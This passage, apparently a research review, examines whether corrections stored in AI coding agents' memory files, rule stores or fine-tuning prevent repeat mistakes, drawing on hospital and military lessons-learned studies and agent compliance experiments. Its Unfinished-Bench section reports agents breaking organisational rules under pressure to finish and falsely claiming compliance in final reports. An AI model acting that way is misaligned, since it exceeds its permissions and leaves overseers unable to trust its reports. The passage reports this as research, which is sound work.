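In Hong Kong, hospital investigators often looked no further than the person who made the mistake. They attributed 46 percent of causes to staff behavior, such as a forgotten check, and usually recommended retraining or a talk at a department meeting. After one patient received the wrong dose of the antibiotic gentamicin, they blamed unclear communication between a nurse, a dispenser and a pharmacist. They didn't explain what had been unclear, and they recommended telling staff about the incident. Kwok and colleagues suggest that the investigators lacked training, since the hospital authority had last run a central course in 2009.

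Calling a recommendation weak doesn't prove that it failed. Kwok and colleagues sorted recommendations by type and didn't measure what happened afterwards. Warburton and colleagues tested the ranking more directly in one intensive care unit, in an abstract for the *39th International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine* (2019). They compared how often staff did the right thing before and after four kinds of change, and the symposium's table gives these results:

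| Kind of change | Compliance before | Compliance after |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing function | 7 of 211 (3%) | 219 of 221 (99%) |
| Automation | 41 of 332 (12%) | 294 of 298 (99%) |
| Standardization | 2 of 12 (17%) | 11 of 14 (79%) |
| Reminder | 22 of 35 (63%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |

The order matches the ranking, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. Compliance in the reminder group was already 63 percent, which left less room for improvement, and the numbers are small. The 95 percent interval for the change after the reminder runs from a fall of about 27 points to a rise of about 21. The reminder may have helped somewhat, but clearly less than the forcing function did.

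The largest test of a physical change comes from the Department of Veterans Affairs, whose investigations of suicides on psychiatric wards had pointed to hazards in the rooms. From late 2007, staff at every hospital with such a ward had to inspect it every three months and remove the hazards they found. Watts, Shiner and colleagues (2016), in *Sustained Effectiveness of the Mental Health Environment of Care Checklist*, report that the suicide rate fell from 4.2 to 0.74 per 100,000 admissions and stayed low for seven years. They contrast this with staff training, whose effects often fade.

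The rate had already been falling, from 6.1 per 100,000 admissions in 2002 to 2.4 in 2007, so the program can't account for the whole difference. But the rate later fell below the 2007 level. At the 2007 rate, there would have been about 16 deaths after the change, and there were five. Watts and colleagues, who work at the center that promotes the ranking, acknowledge that the patients may have changed or that some deaths may have occurred after discharge instead.

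Smaller changes in software can also have large effects. In another British study (summarized by IVTeam, a site about intravenous treatment), an intensive care unit changed how its prescribing system presented the available fluids. The share of patients who received hydroxyethyl starch, a fluid the unit wanted to use less, fell from 54.1 to 3.1 percent and stayed low. Medical opinion about the fluid may have shifted at the same time. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, a 2023 review, found that care improved in 19 of 24 tests of such design changes, most often changes to the default option. This count doesn't measure how much care improved, and researchers may be less likely to publish failures.

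Not all of the evidence supports the ranking. *The 'Double Helix' model of quality monitoring*, a 2026 study of a medical laboratory, counted how often faults came back after corrective action. Among faults found by outside assessors, the fault did not return after about 95 percent of 67 training actions, compared with about 71 percent of seven software changes. Seven is too few for a firm comparison, and the laboratory may have kept software changes for faults that were harder to fix. Still, training evidently works for some problems, such as when people didn't know what to do. Few studies track the results of corrective actions. A 2022 review of the department's root cause analyses included only ten studies, all retrospective, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Does root cause analysis improve patient safety?* (2022).

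### Reviewing work soon after it is done

An after-action review is a meeting, held soon after a job, in which the people who did it discuss what went well, what went badly and what to change. It differs from the after-action reports in military databases, which strangers may read years later.

The evidence for these meetings is fairly strong. In *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013), Tannenbaum and Cerasoli pooled 46 samples and found that reviews improved performance by about 25 percent on average compared with no review. The standardized difference was 0.67, so the average participant with a review would outperform about three quarters of those without one. Keiser and Arthur pooled 61 studies in 2021 and estimated a larger difference of 0.79.

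This is consistent with the audits, because a review can help the people who attend it without the lesson having to reach anyone else. They remember the job, can ask what a criticism means, and often do similar work again soon. In the Navy, commanders, instructors and exercise leaders discussed each ship's performance after fleet exercises, but the reports of these discussions didn't go into the lessons database. Participants could pass the results on to their own crews, but the crews of ships that hadn't taken part would probably never hear of them.

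A user who corrects an agent during a session is in a similar position, because the faulty report is still in the agent's context and "put the code next to it" is clear. The next session lacks that context, so the reviews are good evidence for correcting mistakes promptly but weak evidence for any particular way of storing the correction.

### The surgical checklist in Ontario

In 2009, the World Health Organization introduced a 19-item checklist for surgical teams. A study by Haynes and colleagues that year compared patients before and after hospitals began using it. The 30-day death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent and the share of patients with complications from 11 to 7 percent, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World*. Hospitals around the world soon adopted checklists.

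Ontario then required its hospitals to use surgical safety checklists. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, asked hospitals when they had started using the checklists and compared the three months before with the three months after. According to NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, the study covered 101 hospitals and more than 100,000 operations in each period. The complication rate went from 3.86 to 3.82 percent, and deaths did not change significantly.

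The study was large enough to detect an effect like the one found in 2009. Before the checklist, 0.71 percent of patients died. A fall as steep as the earlier one would have meant more than 300 fewer deaths per 100,000 patients, too large a difference to be masked by chance. A much smaller benefit is still possible.

One likely explanation is that many teams had a checklist but didn't use it properly. *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, an article in The Hospitalist, reports doubt about hospitals' own figures. A government can order a hospital to adopt a checklist more easily than it can make a surgeon stop and go through it. However, the 2009 hospitals achieved their results without completing every item, so the checklist may have mattered less there than a wider change in how teams worked. Ontario's patients also had fewer recorded complications to begin with, which left less room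 for improvement.

Other programs with checklists have done much better. The Incidental Economist's *Why didn't checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* recounts a project led by the physician Peter Pronovost, in which infections from catheters in large veins fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use. The improvement was still there 16 to 18 months later. That project targeted one kind of infection and counted it throughout. Ontario's experience suggests that a written list achieves little by itself, and that adopting a list is a poor indicator of following it.

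### Checking that the problem has stopped

GAO distinguishes follow-up, in which someone is responsible for the change and reports on its progress, from validation, which tests whether the problem has stopped. Both come after a decision to act. A firm that has installed its new report template has completed the follow-up, but it still has to check whether new reports include the codes.

Many organizations follow up only partially. *Experience feedback committees*, a study of hospital departments, examined 206 corrective actions. Departments had named a person responsible for 77 percent of them but set a deadline for only 26 percent. In Hong Kong, officials meet hospital representatives every six months to discuss progress on recommendations, which keeps work on them going but doesn't establish whether patients are safer.

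Validation was rarer still in the US military. Air Force rules required it, but only two of the four major commands that GAO contacted had included it in their programs. The Joint Staff let senior officials close a problem if they judged that the fix had worked. Even the Army, despite its success with friendly fire, had no formal procedure for testing solutions. The Department of Defense argued that testing solutions during exercises isn't always appropriate. GAO accepted this but considered the lack of testing a major reason problems came back. Regional commanders didn't have to test solutions, and they had too little time between exercises to study earlier problems.

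Some problems also need someone with enough authority to solve them. *Lessons about Lessons* (Thomas and Schultz, 2015) describes what changed after the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A team of more than 30 officers collected lessons at the headquarters running the war, and some of the problems they found were beyond that command's power to fix. The Joint Staff set up a committee of senior officers that reviewed progress on those problems every three months. This addressed a weakness that GAO had criticized since 1979. Thomas and Schultz, who both worked on the program, describe the procedure but don't measure its results.

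A good validation test covers enough occasions to show that violations are rare. If the consultant's firm checks 10 new reports and finds every code in place, the true violation rate could still be as high as 26 percent, using a one-sided 95 percent limit. After 50 clean reports, the limit is about 6 percent. An organization may need decades to validate a correction for a problem that arises once a year, which is one reason to simulate the problem in an exercise.

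### Where the comparison with agents holds and where it fails

When a memory file loads automatically, fear of blame and ignorance of the database no longer matter, and the agent doesn't have to spend time searching. But the user still needs time to notice which corrections should last, check their wording and delete old entries. A consultant with a deadline may skip this work for lack of time, as NASA's managers did.

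Irrelevant entries are still a problem even though a model can read hundreds of lines in seconds, and their number grows with every correction. Old entries apply until someone removes them, and loading a rule doesn't replace validation.

The ranking of corrective actions is harder to transfer to AI agents. Reminders fail partly because people get tired, forget and leave their jobs. A model doesn't get tired, and the software sends it the text of the rule at every turn. It may fail to follow the rule for other reasons, and we can't learn how often from hospital studies. Forcing functions are more likely to transfer, because a template that rejects an amount without a code works whether a person or a model fills it in.

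Bad lessons are also a greater risk for agents than for organizations. An experienced manager will often ignore a bad lesson, but an agent may apply it literally in every session, and so may every other agent that shares the same store. But agents are far easier to study than military operations, because a developer can repeat the same tasks with and without a stored correction.

### What this predicts for each carrier

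A memory file is like a written reminder that is always available. If agents respond to reminders as organizations do, the file should lower the rate of repeat violations compared with no memory, but a substantial share of violations should remain even with the rule in the context window. Compliance with a given rule should also fall as unrelated rules are added. If agents follow the rules almost perfectly, or if a hundred extra entries make no difference, the comparison with organizations is misleading.

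A rule store resembles the planning software that Aha and colleagues built. It will probably work better than a long memory file, but no better than a short one, because its advantage is that the agent receives fewer irrelevant rules. Agents will probably comply more often when the software inserts the rule at the right moment than when they have to decide to search for it. The store is likely to fail most often when a new task is worded differently from the old correction, as with Toronto and Singapore.

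Fine-tuning partly resembles staff training, which ranks as weak, but it is more like a changed default in a prescribing system because the change to the weights persists across sessions and doesn't depend on the model finding a rule. It should work best for simple habits that come up often, and it should hold up in long sessions where written rules get lost among other text. But a default, unlike a forcing function, doesn't prevent violations, so some should remain, especially in tasks unlike the training examples. An outdated habit should also be harder to remove than a line in a file. If a fine-tuned model does no better than the same model given a one-sentence written rule, the comparison with defaults is wrong.

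The audits and the Ontario study also suggest that, for all three carriers, storing more corrections would do little to reduce repeated mistakes unless someone checks the work and changes the corrections that fail. A hook, a command that the agent's software runs at a fixed point whatever the model decides, can check the work automatically. If the ranking applies to agents, a hook that blocks a report with missing codes should reduce violations more than any rewording of the rule.

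## Do agents follow corrections written in a memory file?

Agents often follow the rules in memory files, but not reliably. In a study of 268 software projects, they followed the average rule about 60 percent of the times it applied. Other corrections never reach the model because the software stored them where the next session doesn't look. Claude Code is a good system for tracing both kinds of failure because Anthropic documents where each kind of instruction is stored and when it is loaded.

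### Where Claude Code keeps corrections

Users write instructions for Claude Code in files usually named CLAUDE.md. These files and the agent's own notes are plain text, so users can open, edit or delete them.

Claude Code reads instruction files from four places. A company can install one on a computer for everyone who uses it. A user can keep a personal file that applies to all of their projects on that computer. A team can share one in a project's folder, and each member can add a private file for the same project. Claude Code loads the files in that order, from the broadest scope to the narrowest, and combines them, so a later file doesn't replace an earlier one. If the company's file tells the agent to state the currency once at the top of a report and the project's file requires a currency code next to every amount, the model receives both rules. Anthropic warns that the model may then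 pick one arbitrarily.

Claude Code loads instruction files in full but skips any larger than 4 mebibytes. Anthropic recommends keeping files under 200 lines because longer ones take up more of the context window and "reduce adherence". It also recommends rules that are concrete enough to verify, such as "Use 2-space indentation" rather than "Format code properly".

The agent's own notes work differently. When the user corrects the agent, it decides whether the correction would be useful in a future conversation. If so, it saves the correction in a separate file and adds a line to an index named MEMORY.md. At the start of each session, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever comes first. If the index grows past either limit, Claude Code prompts the agent to shorten it. The agent opens the separate files only when it decides it needs them.

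Claude Code keeps these notes for one project on one computer and doesn't copy them to other projects or machines. For software, a project is usually a repository, a folder in which the program Git records the history of changes. The notes stay until the user or the agent edits or deletes them, so they can go out of date.

A user can also tie a rule to certain files, such as everything in a folder named "reports". Claude Code then loads the rule when the agent reads a matching file, which keeps it out of unrelated sessions. An agent that writes a new report without first reading an old one may therefore never receive the rule.

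The instruction file in the project's main folder survives compaction because the software rereads it from the disk afterwards. Instruction files in subfolders and rules tied to file paths return only when the agent next reads a file they apply to.

An agent can also hand part of a job to a subagent, a second agent that works in its own context window and, according to Anthropic, returns only a summary. The subagent doesn't receive the main agent's notes unless it is a fork, which inherits the whole conversation. A subagent may keep its own notes, but Claude Code stores them separately.

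### Where the currency rule can get lost

Suppose the consultant from the earlier example works in Claude Code, keeps each client's documents in a separate project, and makes the currency correction while working on the Toronto report. The agent may decide that the correction applies only to that report and save nothing. If it does save a note, the note goes into the Toronto project's memory, so the session for the Singapore client doesn't load it, even though the correction was worded to cover all client reports.

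Keeping both clients in one project would solve this problem but not all the others. The index line might be "Currency formatting: see feedback_currency.md", with the rule in that other file. The agent would have to realize that it needs to open the file when writing a report for Singapore, much as a NASA manager had to think of searching the lessons database. Putting the whole rule in the index line avoids this step. If the agent gives the appendix to a subagent that hasn't seen the rule, the main report may have the currency codes while the appendix has only dollar signs.

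The consultant could instead put the rule in the personal instruction file, which loads in every session on that computer. Asking the agent to "remember" the rule adds it to the agent's notes, not to this file, so the consultant has to ask for the instruction file by name or edit it directly. A colleague who drafts the next report on another computer still won't have the rule unless the firm puts it in a shared file.

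| Where the rule is | When the model receives it | How the Singapore report can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | During that session, until compaction removes it | The report is drafted in a new session |
| Index of the agent's notes | At the start of each session in the same project and on the same computer | Singapore is a separate project, the line is past the limit, or a subagent does the work |
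| One of the agent's detailed notes | When the agent opens it | The agent doesn't open it |
| Project instruction file | At the start of each session in that project | Singapore is a separate project |
| Rule tied to file paths | When the agent reads a matching file | The agent reads no matching file |
| Personal instruction file | At the start of every session on that computer | A colleague drafts the report, or the consultant uses another computer |

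The "/context" command lists the memory files that Claude Code has loaded into the current session. When the codes are missing from the report and the file isn't on the list, the rule never reached the model. If the file is on the list and contains the rule, the model received the rule but didn't follow it. Rewording the rule can help only in the second case.

OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot also load similar files automatically at the start of a session, according to *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026). Many projects name the file AGENTS.md so that several products can use it. Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent about whether Claude Code reads AGENTS.md. Its memory guide says Claude Code doesn't and tells users to import AGENTS.md into a CLAUDE.md file, but its context window guide allows for AGENTS.md loading in place of CLAUDE.md. A team that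 switches products should therefore check that its corrections still load.

Claude Code sends instruction files as a user message after the system prompt, which contains the product's own instructions. Anthropic offers "no guarantee of strict compliance", even for a rule that loads every time, and recommends a hook for anything that must happen at a fixed point.

### How often agents follow the rules in real projects

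Voria and colleagues studied public software projects that had a memory file and in which Copilot, Claude Code or Codex had written some of the code. They matched 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) with the version of the file in force at the time. A language model extracted 14,902 possible instructions from the files, and the researchers kept those that stated a concrete action and would leave a visible result in the code. They excluded "Run the linter", for example, because the finished code doesn't show whether the agent ran it.

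A second language model wrote a small program for each remaining instruction to check whether a commit followed it. The researchers accepted a program only if it passed at least two test cases and its results largely matched those of another, independently written program. They ran each accepted program on commits that changed files of a relevant type. This left 2,053 instructions, about 14 percent of the original number, and produced 18,594 checks.

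Compliance averaged 59.8 percent per instruction, but few instructions were near that average. Most were followed either in every commit checked (54.4 percent of instructions) or in none (37.3 percent), and only 8.3 percent fell in between.

Small samples explain part of this pattern. Half of the instructions had three or fewer relevant commits, and about a quarter had only one, which forces a rate of 0 or 100 percent. But 86 percent of the instructions with at least five commits also had a rate of 0 or 100 percent, far more than chance alone would produce. If agents had followed every instruction with a probability of 60 percent on each commit, independently of the others, only about 9 percent of instructions with five commits would have had such a rate (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.09).

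Faulty checking programs could also contribute to the split. One of the researchers examined 94 of the accepted programs by hand and found that only 67 (71 percent) correctly tested their instruction. The most common fault was treating an example in the file, such as a particular file name, as a requirement. A program with this fault would fail nearly every commit, so agents would appear never to follow the instruction. Other programs passed any commit in which they found nothing wrong, which would make agents appear always to follow it. The programs also examined whole files rather than just the agent's changes, so some failures may have come from older code.

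The study also had no comparison group without the files, so the 59.8 percent figure may include instructions that agents would have followed anyway, such as using a programming language's standard naming style. Writing a rule down could improve compliance much less for common conventions than for unusual ones.

Agents followed some kinds of instruction more often than others. Compliance averaged 63.6 percent for instructions on how to write the code and 49.2 percent for those on testing, a difference that persisted when the researchers excluded instructions with few commits. Compliance was only 34 percent for instructions on the development process, such as how to word commit messages, but this result came from 50 instructions and was no longer statistically significant after the same exclusion. Copilot followed 66 percent of instructions on average, Claude Code 52 percent and Codex 51 percent,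 but these figures don't rank the products fairly because the projects gave them different instructions.

If the split is real, a user can learn a lot about a rule from the first few times it applies. A consultant who finds the currency codes missing from the first three reports has little reason to expect them in the fourth. But users can't infer much about the other rules in the same file from one that works, so they need to check each correction separately.

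### Does it matter how long the file is or where the rule stands?

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, separated the effect of a written rule from an agent's habits by giving Claude Code a rule that no agent would follow by accident. It had to begin every function (a block of code that does one job) that it wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked". In each session, the agent carried out one of five programming tasks. In sessions without the rule, it wrote 1,669 functions and put the comment in none of them.

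McMillan ran 1,650 sessions in all and varied the length of the file, the position of the rule, the number of files and whether another file contradicted the rule. Extra lines in the longer files covered the topics usually found in such files. With the rule in place, the agent added the comment to roughly two thirds of functions in the main set of tests, whatever the arrangement:

| What varied | Share of functions with the comment |
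|---|---|
| File length: 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60.0, 65.2, 67.7 and 64.0 percent |
| Position in a 250-line file: line 2, 63, 128, 187 or 250 | 67.7, 63.2, 64.0, 64.0 and 61.8 percent |
| Number of files: one, two or four | 67.7, 68.2 and 61.7 percent |
| Contradicting rule in a second file: absent or present | 63.7 and 64.1 percent |

None of these differences was statistically significant. McMillan also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit two hypotheses. The data favored "no effect" by about 10 to 1 for length and 19 to 1 for contradiction. The evidence on position and the number of files is weaker, because it rules out only differences of more than about six percentage points.

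The result for length contradicts Anthropic's guide, which advises keeping files short but gives no measurements. It also counts against the prediction from lessons-learned programs that agents would follow a rule less often as unrelated rules accumulated. Irrelevant entries apparently don't hinder a model the way they hindered NASA's managers, at least when the rule is short and simple. McMillan didn't test longer files or files full of rules that all apply to the same piece of work, and either might still cause trouble.

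The order in which the agent wrote the functions mattered more. Each additional function lowered the odds of compliance (the probability of complying divided by the probability of not complying) by 5.6 percent on average. An agent that starts with a 65 percent chance of adding the comment has odds of 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86. Ten functions later, its odds are 1.86 × 0.944¹⁰ ≈ 1.04, a chance of about 51 percent.

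The decline was uneven and depended on the task. When the agent built an analytics dashboard, it added the comment to 98 percent of the first three functions in component files, but to 14 percent of those from the sixteenth onward. When it built a login system, the rate did not decline overall. McMillan noticed the pattern while examining the data and hadn't planned to test for it, so a new experiment needs to confirm it. The same downward trend appeared in a second code base and with a second model.

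After first leaving out the comment, the agent usually still followed the rule some of the time. In half of the sessions with an omission, the first came by the fourth function. Across all sessions with an omission, the agent added the comment to 55 percent of the functions after the first omission. In the roughly one-tenth of sessions where the agent explicitly acknowledged the rule, it still left the comment out of 28 percent of functions.

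These omissions look much worse when counted by session. Across all five tasks, the agent left out at least one comment in 756 of 1,150 sessions with the rule, or 66 percent. Two of the tasks were so small that the agent usually wrote only one function. McMillan's figures imply that those two tasks account for at most 82 of the 756 sessions. On the three larger tasks, which needed 15 to 18 functions on average, the agent therefore left out at least one comment in at least 674 of 690 sessions, or 98 percent. If agents omit currency codes as often as this agent omitted comments, a report with 16 amounts will almost always lack at least one code, even though most amounts have theirs.

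Compliance also varied by task and model. The agent added the comment to 71 percent of functions when it built the dashboard but to 45 percent when it reorganized an existing sidebar. With the same file, Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied 68 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model, 55 percent. Opus 4.7 complied 82 percent of the time when it wrote code, but it often asked a question instead of starting work, and it ran on a newer version of Claude Code. Anthropic has since released newer models, so these rates may be out of date. Each session also contained only one request, whereas real users reply, add to the task and sometimes repeat the rule.

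### Why do agents break rules they have read?

Agents can overlook a rule, but they also break rules they have read and understood, particularly when a rule stops them from finishing the task. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) placed agents in seven simulated organizations and gave them everyday assignments that they could not complete without breaking a rule. For example, a payment might need two signatures and have only one. The right response was to do what the rule allowed, then stop and report back.

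The rule was in an internal document that the assignment referred to in one version of each task, and in the user's request in another. The researchers tested 12 models whose weights anyone can download, with and without pressure to finish. Under pressure, the agent had instructions not to stop until the task was done, and the software sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early.

Without pressure to finish, the agents broke 32.2 percent of the rules in documents and 4.7 percent of the rules stated by the user. With pressure, they broke 43.6 and 8.5 percent. The rates varied greatly between models. Under pressure, GLM 5.3 broke the rule in a document in 1 percent of runs, and gpt-oss-120b broke it in 90 percent.

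Violations of document rules under pressure are the clearest example of the access–compliance gap, because the agents had almost always seen the rule they broke. Agents broke these rules in 1,016 runs, and the text of the rule had appeared in the model's context in 99.1 percent of them. A language model judged a sample of the transcripts and found that the agent had written the rule in its reasoning before acting in 87 of 98 such cases.

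The judge also recorded the reasons agents gave for breaking rules in 178 cases, including some where the user had stated the rule. Agents cited the user's goal most often, in 83 percent of cases. They cited the opening instruction to finish in 42 percent and the later messages sending them back to work in 37 percent. In 30 percent they argued that an exception to the rule applied. They also said that the tool allowed the action (23 percent), that the person who could approve it was away (20 percent), that the tool would have blocked anything improper (20 percent) and that they were keeping the harm small (19 percent). When agents stopped instead, they cited the rule or the missing approval 88 percent of the time.

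These percentages probably exaggerate the role of pressure, because the sample included only cases where the same model had obeyed the rule without pressure. The reasons the agents gave may also be justifications rather than causes. But the pattern suggests that many of these agents weighed the rule against the request and put the request first, so reminding them of the rule's wording would have helped little.

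The currency rule doesn't create such a conflict, because the agent can add "SGD" and still finish the report. A correction such as "Never send a report to a client before a partner has approved it" could create one. If the consultant asks the agent to send the Singapore report tonight and no partner is available to approve it, the agent has to disobey either the correction or the request.

The difference between documents and user statements may also matter for memory files. Claude Code sends an instruction file as a message from the user, but the agent has to open its own detailed notes with a tool, as it would a company document. Putting a correction in the instruction file might therefore make the agent more likely to follow it once loaded, as well as making it load more reliably. Lee and colleagues didn't test memory files, though, and the source of the rule wasn't the only difference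 in their comparison. When the user stated the rule, the request also named the items it covered, whereas the agent had to work those out from the tools when the rule was in a document.

An agent's own report is a poor way to detect these failures. In 60 of the 178 violations, the agent falsely claimed in its final report that it had complied.

### Can agents follow the file without doing better work?

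Two other studies tested whether memory files help agents complete programming tasks, and neither found a clear benefit. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four combinations of agent and model on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written a memory file. An agent succeeded if its code passed a set of tests. The success rate was 2.4 percent higher on average with the developers' file than without it, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.21). Files written by a language model lowered the success rate slightly, again not significantly, and raised the cost of running the agent by 20 to 23 percent on average.

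Yet the agents clearly responded to the files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python software, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with less than 0.01 times when no file did. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which helps explain the higher cost. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that agents follow the instructions well, and that the success rate failed to rise for some other reason.

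A file can change behavior a great deal without preventing repeat violations, so "well followed" here is compatible with the rates of about 60 percent in the other studies. Using a tool 1.6 times per task instead of almost never is a large change, but it doesn't show that the agent used the tool every time it should have. McMillan's rule had a similarly large effect, raising the share of marked functions from zero to roughly two thirds, but a third were still unmarked.

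Following a rule does not necessarily help the code pass its tests, because the tests in these studies check whether the program works, while many instructions concern how the developers want it written. In McMillan's experiment, sessions with more marked functions did not pass detectably more or fewer tests once task difficulty was taken into account. Similarly, a test that checked only the figures in the Singapore report would give the same result with or without currency codes.

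Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran Claude Code and Codex on up to 17 tasks from three projects, without the project's context file, with all of it in context, or with related notes that the agent could look up. Claude Code passed 53 percent of its runs without the file and 56 percent with it. Codex passed 59 percent without it and 57 percent with it. In the failures that came closest to passing, the agent usually knew what the project required but made a mistake in carrying it out. For example, one task needed a program to renew a login token before it expired. The agent instead wrote code that tried again after the login had failed, a mistake that nothing in the project's file would have prevented.

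Khatri's study is too small to show that the files are useless. It had a more than 40 percent chance of missing even a 30-point difference in success rate, according to the paper's own calculation. The study by Gloaguen and colleagues is larger, but it covers only Python, which models handle well, and it tests whole files rather than single corrections. Many of those files contained project overviews, which didn't help agents find the relevant code any sooner.

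One of Khatri's projects is closer to the case of a user who has corrected an agent. Its file warned that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the suite an average of 3.7 times per session without the warning and 2.4 times with the file in context. The average session also fell from about 45 minutes to 34. The agent solved no more tasks, but a developer waiting for those tests would have noticed the difference. The evidence is thin, since Khatri found the effect after the fact and could compare only four tasks, one of which showed a slight effect in the opposite direction.

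## Does retrieving a stored correction make an agent apply it?

A rule store helps only if the search finds the correction and the agent then follows it. In simple stores, the search is the step that fails most often. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, looked at what three such systems gave an agent just before it had to act on a user's preference. They found an applicable preference in only 7 of 334 cases. By contrast, agents using Vahdat and Vaezipoor's system, Decision Context, reached 95 percent compliance on its makers' own benchmark. The system rewrites corrections as commands and inserts each one at the step where it applies.

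### How a rule store finds an entry

When the consultant says "Put the currency code next to every amount in client reports", the software first has to extract a record from the conversation. Some stores keep the raw message, while others have a language model rewrite it as a short entry. The memory system Mem0 has a model pick out the important information and compare it with similar entries in the store. The model then adds an entry, updates or deletes an old one, or does nothing, according to *GASim* (2026), a paper on simulating social groups. Zep, another memory system, keeps a network of facts and records when each one started and stopped being true, so it can retrieve where a user lived in February even if the user has since moved, as *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) explains.

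The software then indexes the entry, usually in two ways. A keyword index records which words occur in which entries. The standard formula for ranking keyword matches, BM25, favors entries that contain many of the words in a request, particularly words that are rare in the rest of the store. The second index uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software computes an embedding for each entry and one for each new request, then compares them by cosine similarity:

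cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. Keyword search is good at exact terms such as "CAD", while embeddings can match "income" with "revenue".

The two searches score entries on different scales, so adding the scores would make little sense. Vahdat and Vaezipoor's software uses a method called reciprocal rank fusion, which looks only at an entry's position in each list:

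score = 1/(60 + rank by embedding) + 1/(60 + rank by keywords)

A rule that comes first by embedding and tenth by keywords scores 1/61 + 1/70 ≈ 0.0307, while a rule that comes third in both lists scores 1/63 + 1/63 ≈ 0.0317 and so ranks higher. The constant 60 produces this result by shrinking the differences between the top positions. Without it, the first rule would rank higher, with a score of 1 + 1/10 = 1.1 against 1/3 + 1/3 ≈ 0.67.

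Finally, the software puts the highest-scoring entries into the context window, up to a limit. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the limit was ten results and 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

### Why the search misses the currency rule

The next morning, the consultant asks the agent to "draft the quarterly report for our Singapore client." The request doesn't mention currency. It shares the words "client" and "report" with the currency rule, but most entries in a consulting firm's store contain those words too, so they carry little weight in the search. Notes about the Singapore client's managers or its last quarterly report match much better.

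Suppose the rule ranks 40th in the embedding search and 30th in the keyword search. Its combined score is 1/100 + 1/90 ≈ 0.0211, compared with 1/70 + 1/70 ≈ 0.0286 for an entry that ranks tenth in both. If the software inserts ten entries, it will probably leave the rule out. Combining the two searches doesn't help here because both rank the rule low.

Vahdat and Vaezipoor found that this is a general problem with formatting rules. A correction about content, such as which revenue measure to use for large clients, usually resembles the requests it applies to. A rule about how to write amounts applies to almost every report but resembles none of the requests for one. Their software therefore labels each rule as format or content when storing it, and inserts the format rules at the start of every session without a search, as if they were in a memory file.

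Software that searches for corrections only once, at the start of a task, can also miss rules that depend on something the agent discovers later. Suppose the consultant has said, "If a client has less than six months of cash left, put that on the first page." The request for the Singapore report doesn't mention cash, and nobody can tell whether the rule applies until the agent has opened the accounts, which happens after the search.

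### Earlier stores of feedback and edits

*MemPrompt* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022) stored corrections outside the model. It paired GPT-3, an early large language model, with a growing table of questions that GPT-3 had misunderstood. GPT-3 stated what it took each question to mean, and a simulated user corrected it if it was wrong. For example, if asked for a word similar to "good", GPT-3 might offer "wood", which sounds similar. The user would reply that "similar to" means "with similar meaning". The software stored this reply with the original question and added it to the prompt when a similar question came up.

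Madaan and colleagues also tested a version that, much like a memory file, filled the prompt with as many recent corrections as would fit instead of searching for relevant ones. On questions about word relationships, GPT-3 understood 37 percent correctly without memory, 80 percent with the recent corrections and 98 percent with the search. On word puzzles, the figures were 77, 91 and 90 percent. Searching therefore had a large advantage over using recent corrections on the word-relationship questions, but none on the puzzles.

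Those questions were easy to match because they used a limited set of phrasings. Questions about ethics were harder to match. For example, falsifying a time sheet and telling your parents you are studying when you are at a party both involve lying to someone in authority, but the descriptions share hardly any words. GPT-3 scored 34.4 percent on such questions without memory and 38.5 percent with an ordinary embedding search. Madaan and colleagues then trained a second model to predict what kind of feedback a question needed and searched for that feedback instead. This raised the score to 45.2 percent, so most of the gain came from improving the search.

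Users also correct agents by editing the agents' work without comment. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, had GPT-4 compare its draft with the user's edited version and write a short description of the preference behind the changes, such as a liking for bullet points. The software stored the description with an embedding of the document the agent was working on. For each new document, the software found the most similar earlier ones and used their descriptions.

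This search compares a task with earlier tasks rather than with the text of a rule. That could help with the currency codes, because the consultant gave the correction during a request for a Toronto report, which a request for a Singapore report closely resembles. MemPrompt worked the same way, storing each reply under the question that prompted it.

Gao and colleagues tested their system on 200 documents at a time, with GPT-4 playing a user who wanted different styles for different kinds of document. They measured the user's effort as the number of tokens that the user inserted, deleted or replaced:

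| What the agent used | Edits to summaries | Edits to e-mails |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier edits | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description for all documents, updated continually | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Similar earlier drafts with their edits (best result) | 38,560 | 30,949 |
| Descriptions from similar documents (best result) | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| The user's true preferences | 6,573 | 1,851 |

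The descriptions cut editing by 32 percent for summaries and 73 percent for e-mails. Showing the agent the raw edits helped less, and barely helped with e-mails. The agent apparently made better use of a stated preference than of examples from which it had to infer one. When a single description covered all documents, summaries needed more editing than with no memory, because a style that suited movie reviews spoiled the summaries of news articles. Even the best version needed far more editing than an agent given the true preferences, so it must often have inferred or retrieved the wrong ones.

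### How Decision Context turns corrections into commands

Vahdat and Vaezipoor designed Decision Context for agents that use tools over many steps. It processes both conversations and the record of the agent's actions. It first groups successive corrections by the same person in the same conversation, ending a group when the person accepts the result. If the consultant asks for currency symbols and two messages later asks for codes instead, the software can keep only the request for codes.

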